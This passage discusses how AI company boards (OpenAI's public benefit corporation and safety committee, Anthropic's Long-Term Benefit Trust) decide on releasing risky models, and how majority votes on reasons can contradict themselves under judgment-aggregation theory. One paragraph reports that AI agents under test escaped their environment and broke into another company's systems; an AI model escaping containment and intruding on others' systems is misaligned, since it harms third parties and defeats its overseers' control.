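Profit can still count as a means to the mission. Anthropic argued in 2023 that good safety research depends on having the most advanced models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. An OpenAI director could similarly argue that revenue from a release would fund safety work. The agreement bars her from counting the stockholders' gains for their own sake, but it is much less clear that she must ignore what the company could do with the money. An absolutist would still have to ask whether the release crossed the limit, whatever the money paid for.

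The directors' options under the three arrangements are roughly as follows.

| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI's PBC, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders' returns | The main aim | One of three interests to balance | Directors must disregard them |
| Effects on the public | Matter when they affect the company's long-term interests | Matter in themselves | Matter as part of the mission |
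| An absolute limit on risk | Defensible as protection for the company | Defensible as a way to strike the balance | Defensible as a reading of the mission |
| Releasing above the safety bar for profit alone | Possible, if lawful | Hard to defend | Forbidden |

A company may also have bound itself on particular moral questions. The California agreement requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. In the OpenAI Charter, the company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If that happened, a director who thought continuing to compete was best for the world would have to argue against an existing commitment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's reorganisation,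 notes that OpenAI has given little public sign of how it regards this promise today.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). His decision is subject to the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of members of the Foundation's board. Under the California agreement, the committee has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

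In the worked example, such a committee could stop the release even if C and E were right that the risk is below the safety bar, because meeting the bar would be necessary for release but would not guarantee it. The committee can halt a release that the company wants, but nothing in the agreement lets it order one that the company does not want. If A sat on a committee of three of the five directors and persuaded one other member, the two could stop a release that the remaining three directors wanted. If B and D were the committee's majority instead, they would probably not use this power. A board that sets up such a committee therefore gives extra weight to the committee members' moral views, provided they favour caution.

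Anthropic relies more on choosing the right directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Legally it is a purpose trust, which means that its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose instead of to benefit named people, as most trusts do (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' interests with the public's. They hold a single special share, called Class T, which lets them vote in board elections but pays them nothing.

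The October filing describes the directors whom the Trust generally has authority to elect and remove as a majority of the board. Ortutay's account of the seven seats is more complicated:

- The Trust elects three directors by itself.
- The other stockholders elect three. The seven founders jointly hold one Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes in these elections.
- The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

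If the Trust wanted to delay a release and the founders did not, it could therefore replace only three of the seven directors without anyone's consent, one short of a majority. Gadinis points out that the Trust also cannot make everyday decisions for the directors. It would have to replace directors and hope their successors voted differently, and by then the model might already be on sale.

The founders could also disagree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split the same way as the public stockholders' votes. This is a small example of a group deciding in advance what to do when its members disagree. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

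Anthropic set up the Trust with "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, adds that the agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how anyone could dissolve the Trust.

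The Trust has at least used its main power. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. He now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing. But it is unclear who at Anthropic would make the final decision to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, did not recall the filing explicitly requiring such a decision to go to the board. In 2023 Anthropic expected its board to make the most consequential decisions, but the company could set aside that expectation more easily than a rule.

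Legal authority can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive and did so in 2023, but he returned within days after pressure from staff and investors.

### How OpenAI's committee has used its power

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He also said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

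This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company sends it, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a serious conflict. Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied a fixed limit or weighed the risks against the benefits. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee's judgment, or that the committee has so far asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

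Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony in September 2026, but it doubted whether the committee was independent and well equipped enough for its job. Kolter was then the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The other directors had to consider stockholders' returns in some meetings and disregard them in others, which is not easy. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker quotes, says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined in July also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

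Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, even though the committee's members are part-time. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation and that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". It makes sense to keep researchers where the models are, but a committee that depends entirely on the company for information will find it hard to discover what the company has missed.

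The coalition's most important complaint for a divided board is that OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue. The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right apply only to such issues. Suppose the model in the worked example passes its tests and the directors must decide whether to launch it this month or after another round of checks. A might call this a safety question, and D a question of commercial timing. If D is right, stockholders' returns count again. So the directors could settle much of their moral disagreement in what looks like a dispute about definitions.

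In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computer systems. California's attorney general later sued the Foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight. A court has yet to decide whether he is right, but the deference that company law gives directors does not protect the company from other laws.

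OpenAI has since appointed another director who sits only on the Foundation's board, as the agreement required within a year. He is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He joined the safety committee in September 2026 and attends meetings of the PBC's board without a vote. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He is a cautious and well-informed addition to the committee, but, as *OpenAI Report Card* points out, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays a report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents and that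 OpenAI had not answered a journalist's question about his view of them.

A public report could clear up some of these doubts. OpenAI agreed to publish one at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. None had appeared by September 2026, and there was no news of one by early December, more than a year after the agreement. Anthropic (2026) has published a *Public Benefit Report*, which it plans to repeat every year. The Trust wrote the closing commentary, but the company wrote most of the report about itself, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic says it values than of how its directors resolve their disagreements.

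### What is left for the directors

None of the three legal arrangements clearly excludes any of the five directors' positions on Q, although each of them affects the reasons a director can safely give. Once the directors have read the law, the company's charter and any agreements with regulators, they still have to answer these questions for themselves:

- Is there a level of catastrophic risk that no benefit can justify, or can a large enough benefit outweigh any risk?
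- If there is a limit, why should it be 1 in 1,000 and not some other number?
- How sure must the board be that the risk is below the limit?
- How should it weigh people whom a release might harm against people whom a delay might harm, including those not yet born?
- In a PBC, how much should stockholders' returns count against the interests of everyone else?
- Where only the mission counts, may directors consider what the company could do for the mission with the extra revenue?
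- Is the decision about safety at all, and who should settle that if the directors disagree?
- Should the company ever hold back a model that has met all of its own thresholds?

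## Putting the question to the board, and why majority votes can contradict each other

A board can only pass or reject motions, so it cannot vote on a question such as "How much risk is acceptable?" Somebody, usually the chair or the company secretary, has to turn the moral question into claims that each director can accept or reject. The choice of claims can change what the board decides.

### Turning a moral question into claims

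The drafter should first separate facts from principles. The motion "Releasing the model is unacceptably dangerous" mixes the two. A director might reject it because she thinks the risk is small or because she thinks it is worth taking, and if the motion failed, nobody would know which the board believed. The worked example therefore separates P, the factual claim that the risk is above the safety bar of 1 in 1,000, from Q, the moral claim that no benefit justifies exceeding that bar.

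Before anyone votes on P, the motion should state what counts as a catastrophe and over what period. Otherwise one director might count only deaths in the first year, while another might count any disaster the model ever contributes to, and they could vote differently on P even though they agree about all the evidence.

The drafter should then state how the reasons lead to the conclusion. The five directors already agree that R, the duty to delay, holds exactly when P and Q both do, but another board might not. One of its directors might think that a risk above the bar obliges the company to add safeguards rather than delay. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that a group can handle such a disagreement by having its members also judge the link between the reasons and the conclusion.

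The reasons should also be logically independent, so that a director could accept or reject them in any combination without contradicting herself. The drafter can check this by trying to imagine a sensible person for each combination. A accepts both P and Q, B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q. Nobody on the board rejects both, but somebody could, by thinking that the model is quite safe and that large benefits would excuse a greater risk anyway, so P and Q pass. They would fail if P read "the release carries a risk that the company may not impose", because accepting that would already mean accepting a moral limit. List and Pettit require independence because votes on interdependent reasons can contradict each other before the group reaches its conclusion.

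### Three votes that do not fit together

The chair now takes a vote on each claim.

| Claim | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: the risk is above the bar | A, B, D | C, E | Accepted, 3 to 2 |
| Q: no benefit justifies a risk above the bar | A, C, E | B, D | Accepted, 3 to 2 |
| R: the bar obliges the company to delay | A | B, C, D, E | Rejected, 4 to 1 |

The board has officially found that the risk is above the bar and that the company may never exceed the bar, yet it has rejected the conclusion that follows from these findings. Each director's own judgments are consistent. The contradiction arises because only director A belongs to both the majority for P and the majority for Q.

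An employee who asked why the company was releasing the model would get no good answer. B and D would tell her that the benefits justify the risk, which the board rejected when it accepted Q, and C and E would tell her that the risk is low, which the board rejected when it accepted P. If the model later caused harm, the minutes would show that the board knowingly broke its own rule, although no individual director did so.

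The board could avoid this problem by voting only on whether to release. As List and Pettit recount, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only method of choosing between two options that works for every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds properly when someone changes her vote. The difficulty therefore comes from wanting the group to have reasons as well as a decision. Most boards want reasons because they have to explain their decisions to regulators, staff and stockholders, and want to treat the next model the same way.

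A board can also contradict itself when it votes on the three claims at different meetings. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A board might adopt Q at a strategy meeting, accept P months later when test results arrive, and approve the release in the autumn. The members may not notice the contradiction unless someone rereads the old minutes.

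### From the courtroom to the company

Lawyers noticed the problem before philosophers did. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), two American law professors, complained that theories of how appeal courts decide cases did not account for appeal judges deciding in groups. The standard example, which List and Pettit take from *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993), is a lawsuit over a contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

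| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each of the two issues and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992, but *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) credits the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson with describing something similar in the 1830s, and Vacca with doing so in 1921.

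Legal doctrine determines which issues matter in a court's decision. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem can affect any group that bases its decisions on reasons, even without such doctrine. In his example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the risk is above a tolerable threshold and the protection would bring it below. One employee doubts that the protection would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third accepts both conditions. Each condition therefore has the support of two of the three employees, but two of the three vote to keep the pay rise.

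Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. He chose "discursive" because the problem comes from reasoning together, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. The group can let the majority decide every claim, in which case it may contradict itself, or insist on consistency, which may mean overruling a majority on something.

The dilemma also arises when any one of several reasons would be enough to justify a decision. Suppose a board will delay a model if its security is weak or its testing was inadequate. Two directors think only the security is weak, two think only the testing was inadequate, and the fifth is satisfied with both. Each complaint fails by three votes to two, so the board finds neither problem, even though four of the five directors want to delay the model.

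### What List and Pettit proved

List and Pettit showed in 2002 that replacing majority voting with another rule, such as requiring four votes out of five, does not solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its denial. In the worked example, R stands in for "P and Q".

List and Pettit proved that no procedure satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always producing group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. They assume that each member's own judgments have those last three properties.

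| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out in a boardroom |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of members' judgments, so long as each member's own are complete, consistent and deductively closed | A chair who will not count the votes because the directors disagree too much |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members trade judgments with one another | Extra weight for the director who knows most about AI |
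| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a claim depends only on members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Requiring four votes for moral claims and three for factual ones, or working out R from the votes on P and Q |
| Completeness | For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its denial | Leaving Q undecided |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its denial | Minutes that affirm P and also deny it |
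| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts | Accepting P and Q but not R |

List and Pettit think that universal domain is hard to dispute and that anonymity is compelling, but they admit that systematicity is demanding. It does look odd for a board, since a director might reasonably want a larger majority for a permanent moral limit than for a finding about one model. The theorem shows only that directors must give up at least one of the six conditions, not that they must contradict themselves. They might talk until their views are similar enough for majority voting to work, which would relax universal domain, or adopt a voting procedure that relaxes one of the other conditions.

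### Why no rule can meet all six conditions

One awkward board is enough to show the idea of the proof. It has five members, whose views differ slightly from those of A to E.

| Directors | P | Q | R | Not R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two who accept both reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One who accepts only P | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One who accepts only Q | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One who rejects both | No | No | No | Yes |
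| Yes votes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Under anonymity, only the number of yes votes matters, not who casts them. Under systematicity, the same number of yes votes must have the same effect for every claim. P, Q and "not R" each have three yes votes, so the board must accept either all three or none.

If the board accepts all three, deductive closure makes it accept R as well, because R follows from P and Q. It then accepts both R and "not R", which is inconsistent.

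If the board accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept R, since it has not accepted "not R". But P follows from R, so deductive closure requires it to accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of them. This option therefore fails as well, and the board has no others.

The argument also applies to boards that don't use majority voting, such as one that requires four votes, or even one that accepts a claim only when an odd number of directors vote for it. It extends to larger boards with an odd number of members, because adding one director who accepts both reasons and one who rejects both gives P, Q and "not R" one more vote each, so their vote totals remain equal. Boards with an even number of members have a simpler problem. If half the directors accept R and half accept "not R", the two claims have equal support, so the board must accept both or neither.

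### Weaker conditions do not help much

Since systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, later researchers tried replacing it. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) separates it into independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on a claim to depend only on members' judgments on that claim. Neutrality requires the group to use the same rule for every claim. A board that kept independence but dropped neutrality could require four votes to accept Q and three to accept P.

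List reviews several theorems showing that such changes gain little. In 2006 Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees kept systematicity but dropped anonymity, and found that the only procedures left were dictatorships, in which one member's judgments always become the group's. Other researchers replaced systematicity with independence and a requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept. These conditions also leave only dictatorships when the claims have enough logical connections. Some versions of this result add monotonicity, the condition that extra support for a claim never causes the group to reject it.

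P, Q and R have slightly fewer connections than those theorems need, so the result for them is a little less bleak. According to *Classification aggregation* (2026), only oligarchies judge each claim separately, stay consistent and respect unanimity. In an oligarchy, the board accepts a claim exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it.

Having a separate rule for each claim does not help. Suppose all five directors accept Q. Then each director's vote on R must match her vote on P, and the board's judgments on P and R must match too. The board must therefore use the same rule for P and R. The same argument works for Q and R, so the board ends up using the same rule for every claim.

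An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, and the only oligarchy that treats all five directors equally includes all five. Few boards would want to make safety findings under that rule, because if four directors thought the risk was above the bar and one disagreed, the board would officially find that the risk was not above it.

### The relation to Arrow's theorem

These results resemble a more famous one about rankings. Suppose a board of three adds a limited release as a third option. One director ranks release first, then limited release, then delay. Another ranks limited release first, then delay, then release. The third ranks delay first, then release, then limited release. Majorities prefer release to limited release, limited release to delay, and delay to release, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century.

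In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. With three or more options, no method of combining members' rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of rankings
- respect unanimous preferences
- rank each pair of options solely by how members rank that pair
- avoid making one member a dictator.

List and Pettit compared their theorem with Arrow's in 2004. A ranking can be rewritten as a set of judgments, such as "delay is better than release", and Condorcet's circle then becomes a case of the discursive dilemma. The translation does not work as well in the other direction. If we know that B accepts P and rejects Q, we know which set of judgments B likes best, but not how B ranks the others. List and Pettit concluded that neither theorem follows straightforwardly from the other. Their theorem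 requires anonymity, which is stronger than ruling out dictators, and systematicity, which is stronger than Arrow's condition about pairs, but it does not need his condition about unanimous preferences. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), this lack of overlap left open how combining preferences relates to combining judgments.

For the board, a limited release might be a sensible compromise, but it would also create a second way for majority votes to conflict.

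### How often would this happen?

A practical director may object that impossibility theorems show only that every rule of a certain kind fails for some combination of views, and that this combination might be very rare.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) estimates the probability of such a contradiction. With two reasons, each member can hold one of four positions: accept both, accept only P, accept only Q, or reject both. A board of five can therefore divide in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. In 150 of these, separate majorities accept P and Q, but a majority rejects R. If members choose their positions independently and all four are equally likely, the probability of a contradiction is 150/1,024, or about 15 per cent. List's own figures are 9 per cent for three members and 22 per cent for eleven, and the probability approaches 25 per cent as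 groups grow.

Real directors do not choose their positions at random, and the estimate depends heavily on how they choose. Cautious people, for example, may tend both to see more danger and to favour absolute limits. If each director has a 40 per cent chance of accepting both reasons, a 40 per cent chance of rejecting both, and a 10 per cent chance of each mixed position, List's formula gives a board of five about a 5 per cent chance of contradictory majority votes. The chance is 36 per cent if almost nobody rejects both reasons and the other three positions are equally likely. The board in the worked example is closer to the second case, since none of its members rejects both reasons.

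List also considers a case in which both reasons are true and each member has between a 50 and a 71 per cent chance of judging each one correctly. A contradiction then becomes almost certain as the group grows. If each member's chance is 70 per cent, the probability of a contradiction on a board of five is about 22 per cent, and it rises to 36 per cent if the conclusion depends on three true reasons instead of two. This model fits P better than Q because it assumes that there is a correct answer. It also assumes that directors make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they have all read the same safety report.

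Liu and Xia use a more realistic model, in which members' underlying views can be related in any way and only the random errors are independent. As the group grows, the probability of a contradiction stays at zero, shrinks towards zero (quickly or slowly), or remains well above zero, depending on the voting rule, the logic of the claims and the range of members' views. This is useful for planning a referendum, but a low probability of contradiction in a group of 5,000 gives a board of five little reassurance.

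There is little evidence from real groups. Liu and Xia attribute this to many of the groups concerned making rare, high-stakes decisions in private, as boards also do. Some cases have been found in courts, which publish their reasoning. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) cites *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court decided whether a convicted murderer should get a new trial because the prosecution had used his confession. Five of the nine justices thought the confession was coerced, and a different set of five thought that using it was not harmless, but only four believed both. The man got a new trial because one justice, who did not think the confession was coerced, accepted the majority's view on that point. The legal scholar David Cohen has found eleven Supreme Court decisions before 2010 with a similar pattern, in which the court held that a precedent was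 good law and applied to the case, but did not uphold it.

List gives the example of a 1990 vote in which Californians accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third. Fewer than 6 per cent of the voters in a sample had supported that exact combination. A vote on the whole package would presumably have failed, but nobody held one, so there was no actual contradiction.

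So the practical director is right about boards that mostly agree, but a board closely divided on two separate reasons has somewhere between a 5 and 36 per cent chance of producing contradictory majorities, which is too high to ignore. The lack of reported cases in companies is weak evidence that such contradictions are rare, because a board that votes only on the final decision will never discover that majorities of its members accepted the reasons against it.

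### How the wording changes the result

Suppose the drafter finds Q too complicated and splits it into "there is a limit that no benefit can justify exceeding" and "the limit is 1 in 1,000". E might think that the right limit is 1 in 10,000. E would still accept Q, since a risk above 1 in 1,000 is also above 1 in 10,000, but would have to reject the claim that the limit is 1 in 1,000. B and D reject that claim too, because they do not think there is a limit. The board therefore accepts a limit by three votes to two and rejects the number by three votes to two, even though three directors think the company may never go above 1 in 1,000. The split also fails the test of independence, because nobody can accept the number and deny that there is a limit.

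A better version of the second claim would be "any limit the company adopts should be 1 in 1,000 or stricter". Directors who oppose limits can now vote either way on it. But the result can then depend on whether the board votes once or twice. Suppose E would set the limit at 1 in 100. If the chair puts Q to the board as a single claim, only A and C accept it, and it fails. If the chair splits it, A, C and E vote for having a limit. A and C also vote for the number, and so does D, who would prefer no limit but thinks a lax one would be worthless. Both parts pass by three votes to two, so the board adopts the absolute limit of 1 in 1,000 that it would have rejected in a single vote, although no director has changed their mind.

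Splitting a claim in this way can only help it pass, because anyone who accepts the whole claim must also accept each part. A director who wants Q to pass therefore has a reason to ask for separate votes, and an opponent has a reason to insist on a single vote.

The drafter also has to choose which claims count as reasons. A starts from the principle and the evidence and concludes that the company must delay. B might instead start from the judgement that it would plainly be wrong to withhold such a useful model over a risk of 1 in 500, and conclude that there cannot be an absolute limit at 1 in 1,000. People often test moral principles against their verdicts on particular cases, and this is not illogical. As List and Pettit put it, "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". A list that labels P and Q "reasons" and R "conclusion" therefore favours A's way of reasoning.

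Asking directors for numbers instead of yes-or-no verdicts does not remove the problem either. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The middle estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the middle estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates also produces a mismatch. A board could run into the same difficulty if it estimated the chance of someone stealing a model, the chance that a theft would lead to catastrophe, and the overall risk from theft.

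A drafter can at least check in advance whether majority votes on a list of claims could contradict each other. List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation*, explains that this can happen only if the claims and their denials include three or more statements that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were removed. P, Q and "not R" are such a set. If the board voted only on P and Q, it could not contradict itself, although it would still have to decide what to do. If the list does contain such a set, the directors should agree on the wording and on which claims to vote on before they see the test results, just as they should settle in advance whose views count.

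## Discussing the question before the vote

The board has accepted P and Q but rejected R, which follows from them. Before it changes how it votes, it could keep discussing the question. Despite the impossibility theorem, majority voting gives consistent results when members see the question in a similar enough way, even if they disagree about the answer.

### When majority votes cannot conflict

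In 2001 List described a condition, unidimensional alignment, that guarantees consistent majorities. As List and Pettit explain it, the members must be able to stand in a single line, in the same order for every claim, so that all those who accept a claim are on one side of all those who reject it. The supporters may be on the left for one claim and on the right for another.

The five directors cannot form such a line. A is the only one who accepts R, so she must stand at one end. The vote on P requires B and D to stand nearer to her than C and E do, and the vote on Q requires the reverse.

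But suppose B and D read a new safety test and conclude that the risk is below the bar, though they still reject Q. The directors' positions could then be as follows.

| | A | C | E | B | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| R | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

E is in the middle of the line, so E is the median member. The majority agrees with E on all three claims, as it must with the median member of any aligned board. The supporters of a claim form an unbroken run from one end of the line, so whether E accepts or rejects the claim, both directors on at least one side of E must do the same, which makes three. The majority therefore always agrees with E, and because E's judgments are consistent, the board's are too.

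The argument works for any odd number of members. An even number leaves two people in the middle, and the vote is tied whenever they disagree.

### What it would take to change the result

A board can also avoid the contradiction without lining up. If only D changes position and rejects P, then P fails three votes to two, Q still passes, and R still fails. These results are consistent, and the company releases the model. The directors still cannot form a line, because B accepts only P while C and E accept only Q.

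The board could reach a consistent vote for delay if B came to accept Q and C came to accept P. A, B and C would then accept both reasons. P and Q would each pass four to one, and R three to two.

The board can resolve the contradiction in favour of release if one director changes their mind, but resolving it in favour of delay takes two. Each of the five directors could change position on either P or Q, which makes ten possible single changes. Six of these remove the contradiction, and all six lead to release. The other four leave it in place. A chair who keeps the meeting going until the contradiction disappears may therefore be steering the board towards release without meaning to.

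Release may still be the right choice, since four of the five directors wanted it from the start. But consistent votes are poor evidence that the discussion has improved anyone's judgment. D might reject P because a new test was reassuring or because it was late, and the votes would be the same either way.

### Does discussion bring people into line?

List and Pettit cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work as a reason to doubt that discussion brings people's views closer together. The most direct evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for a weekend, and interview them again at the end. The participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another.

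List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine such polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. They tested whether discussion brought people's rankings of the options closer to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

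A board's options fall naturally on a line from delay through limited release to full release. A ranking that puts delay first, full release second and limited release last does not fit this line. One director with that ranking was enough to create the circle of majority preferences on the three-member board described earlier. If she came to prefer limited release to full release, the circle would disappear and limited release would beat both other options.

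In the polls, the share of participants whose rankings fitted the best available line rose by an average of 10 percentage points. Agreement about which option was best rose on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell slightly. Participants therefore became clearer about what they disagreed about, but did not agree more overall. Where the researchers could measure factual knowledge, this share rose by about 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the increase.

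However, the gains came on issues that the public had not argued about much. The three most familiar issues (the monarchy, Australia's head of state and an airport in New Haven) showed no average gain. Directors of an AI company have probably argued about catastrophic risk for years, so they may gain little from another debate about Q. Discussion seems more likely to help with P, which concerns a new model and new test results.

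The polls also measured how people rank options, which they can do in an orderly way while their judgments on connected claims still conflict. All five directors in the worked example could rank delay, limited release and full release along the same line and still produce contradictory votes on P, Q and R. Comparing interviews from before and after a weekend also cannot separate the effect of talking from that of the briefing papers and the experts.

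### Moral verdicts reached in groups

Discussion may also change what people decide. Psychologists study this with dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. They call approval of such an act a utilitarian judgment, after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. B and D are closer to that judgment than the three absolutists are.

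Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, found that groups approved of such acts more than individuals did. Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, describes the two experiments in detail. In one scenario, a journalist discovers that a foreign government ordered a murder and keeps quiet to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs.

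The first experiment had 73 participants in 16 groups. They privately rated sixteen choices like the journalist's from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of them, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each, and afterwards everyone privately rated all sixteen again. The groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the private ratings, but the private ratings were no different after the discussion than before it.

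The second experiment put 70 people in 15 groups on video calls. The average rating was 3.87 before the discussion, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 afterwards. Only the rise from 3.87 to 4.11 was statistically significant, and it is small on a seven-point scale. The more important finding for a board is that people agreed to group verdicts they did not fully share. The company's staff might similarly learn little from a unanimous resolution on Q about what the directors believe.

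Keshmirian suggests that people find it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule when they share the decision. Participants in the second experiment reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private one. They reported even less after the final private ratings, but those ratings were no more utilitarian than the group's, so lower stress cannot be the whole explanation. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to separate the possible causes and found that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but no less to moral rules. On a board, that would give B's and D's arguments about benefits more influence without making anyone care less about the limit.

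Other experiments found the opposite shift. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9 per cent of judgments were utilitarian when people answered by intuition, 43.7 per cent when they deliberated alone and 37.0 per cent when they discussed the question in a group. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* found that adults also chose the utilitarian option less often in groups than alone. The adolescents showed little overall change, because about as many switched in one direction as in the other.

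Some groups do overcome a moral disagreement. Navajas and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked more than 3,000 people at live events to judge moral scenarios and then discuss them in threes. Groups that reached agreement often included members who were unsure of their extreme views and a member who was confident in a moderate one. A confident moderate would find Q harder, because a board cannot partly adopt an absolute limit in the way that three people can settle on a middling score for how acceptable an act is.

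We can't predict from these experiments whether discussion will push a board towards release or delay. The results are mixed, and in Keshmirian's scenarios the benefits had already arrived, whereas directors have to judge a very small and uncertain chance of enormous harm. The gap between private and public verdicts seems more likely to carry over to boards, because directors have to work together for years and so have more reason than strangers in a laboratory to go along with the group.

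### Polarisation and silence on boards

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to one another. If most of a board started out relaxed about a risk, discussion could make the directors more relaxed even if nobody produced new evidence.

Discussion does not always make a group's view more extreme. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 deliberative polls in which 372 small groups discussed 139 issues, giving 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. The group's average view moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4 per cent of the pairings, and towards the middle in most of the others. The average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, so the result was not due to people keeping their original views.

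Luskin and colleagues think three features of the polls help explain this. The organisers do not ask participants to reach a decision, they discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussions, and they choose participants at random and assign them to groups at random. A board has to reach a decision, usually by open vote, and its members often have similar careers and may have chosen one another.

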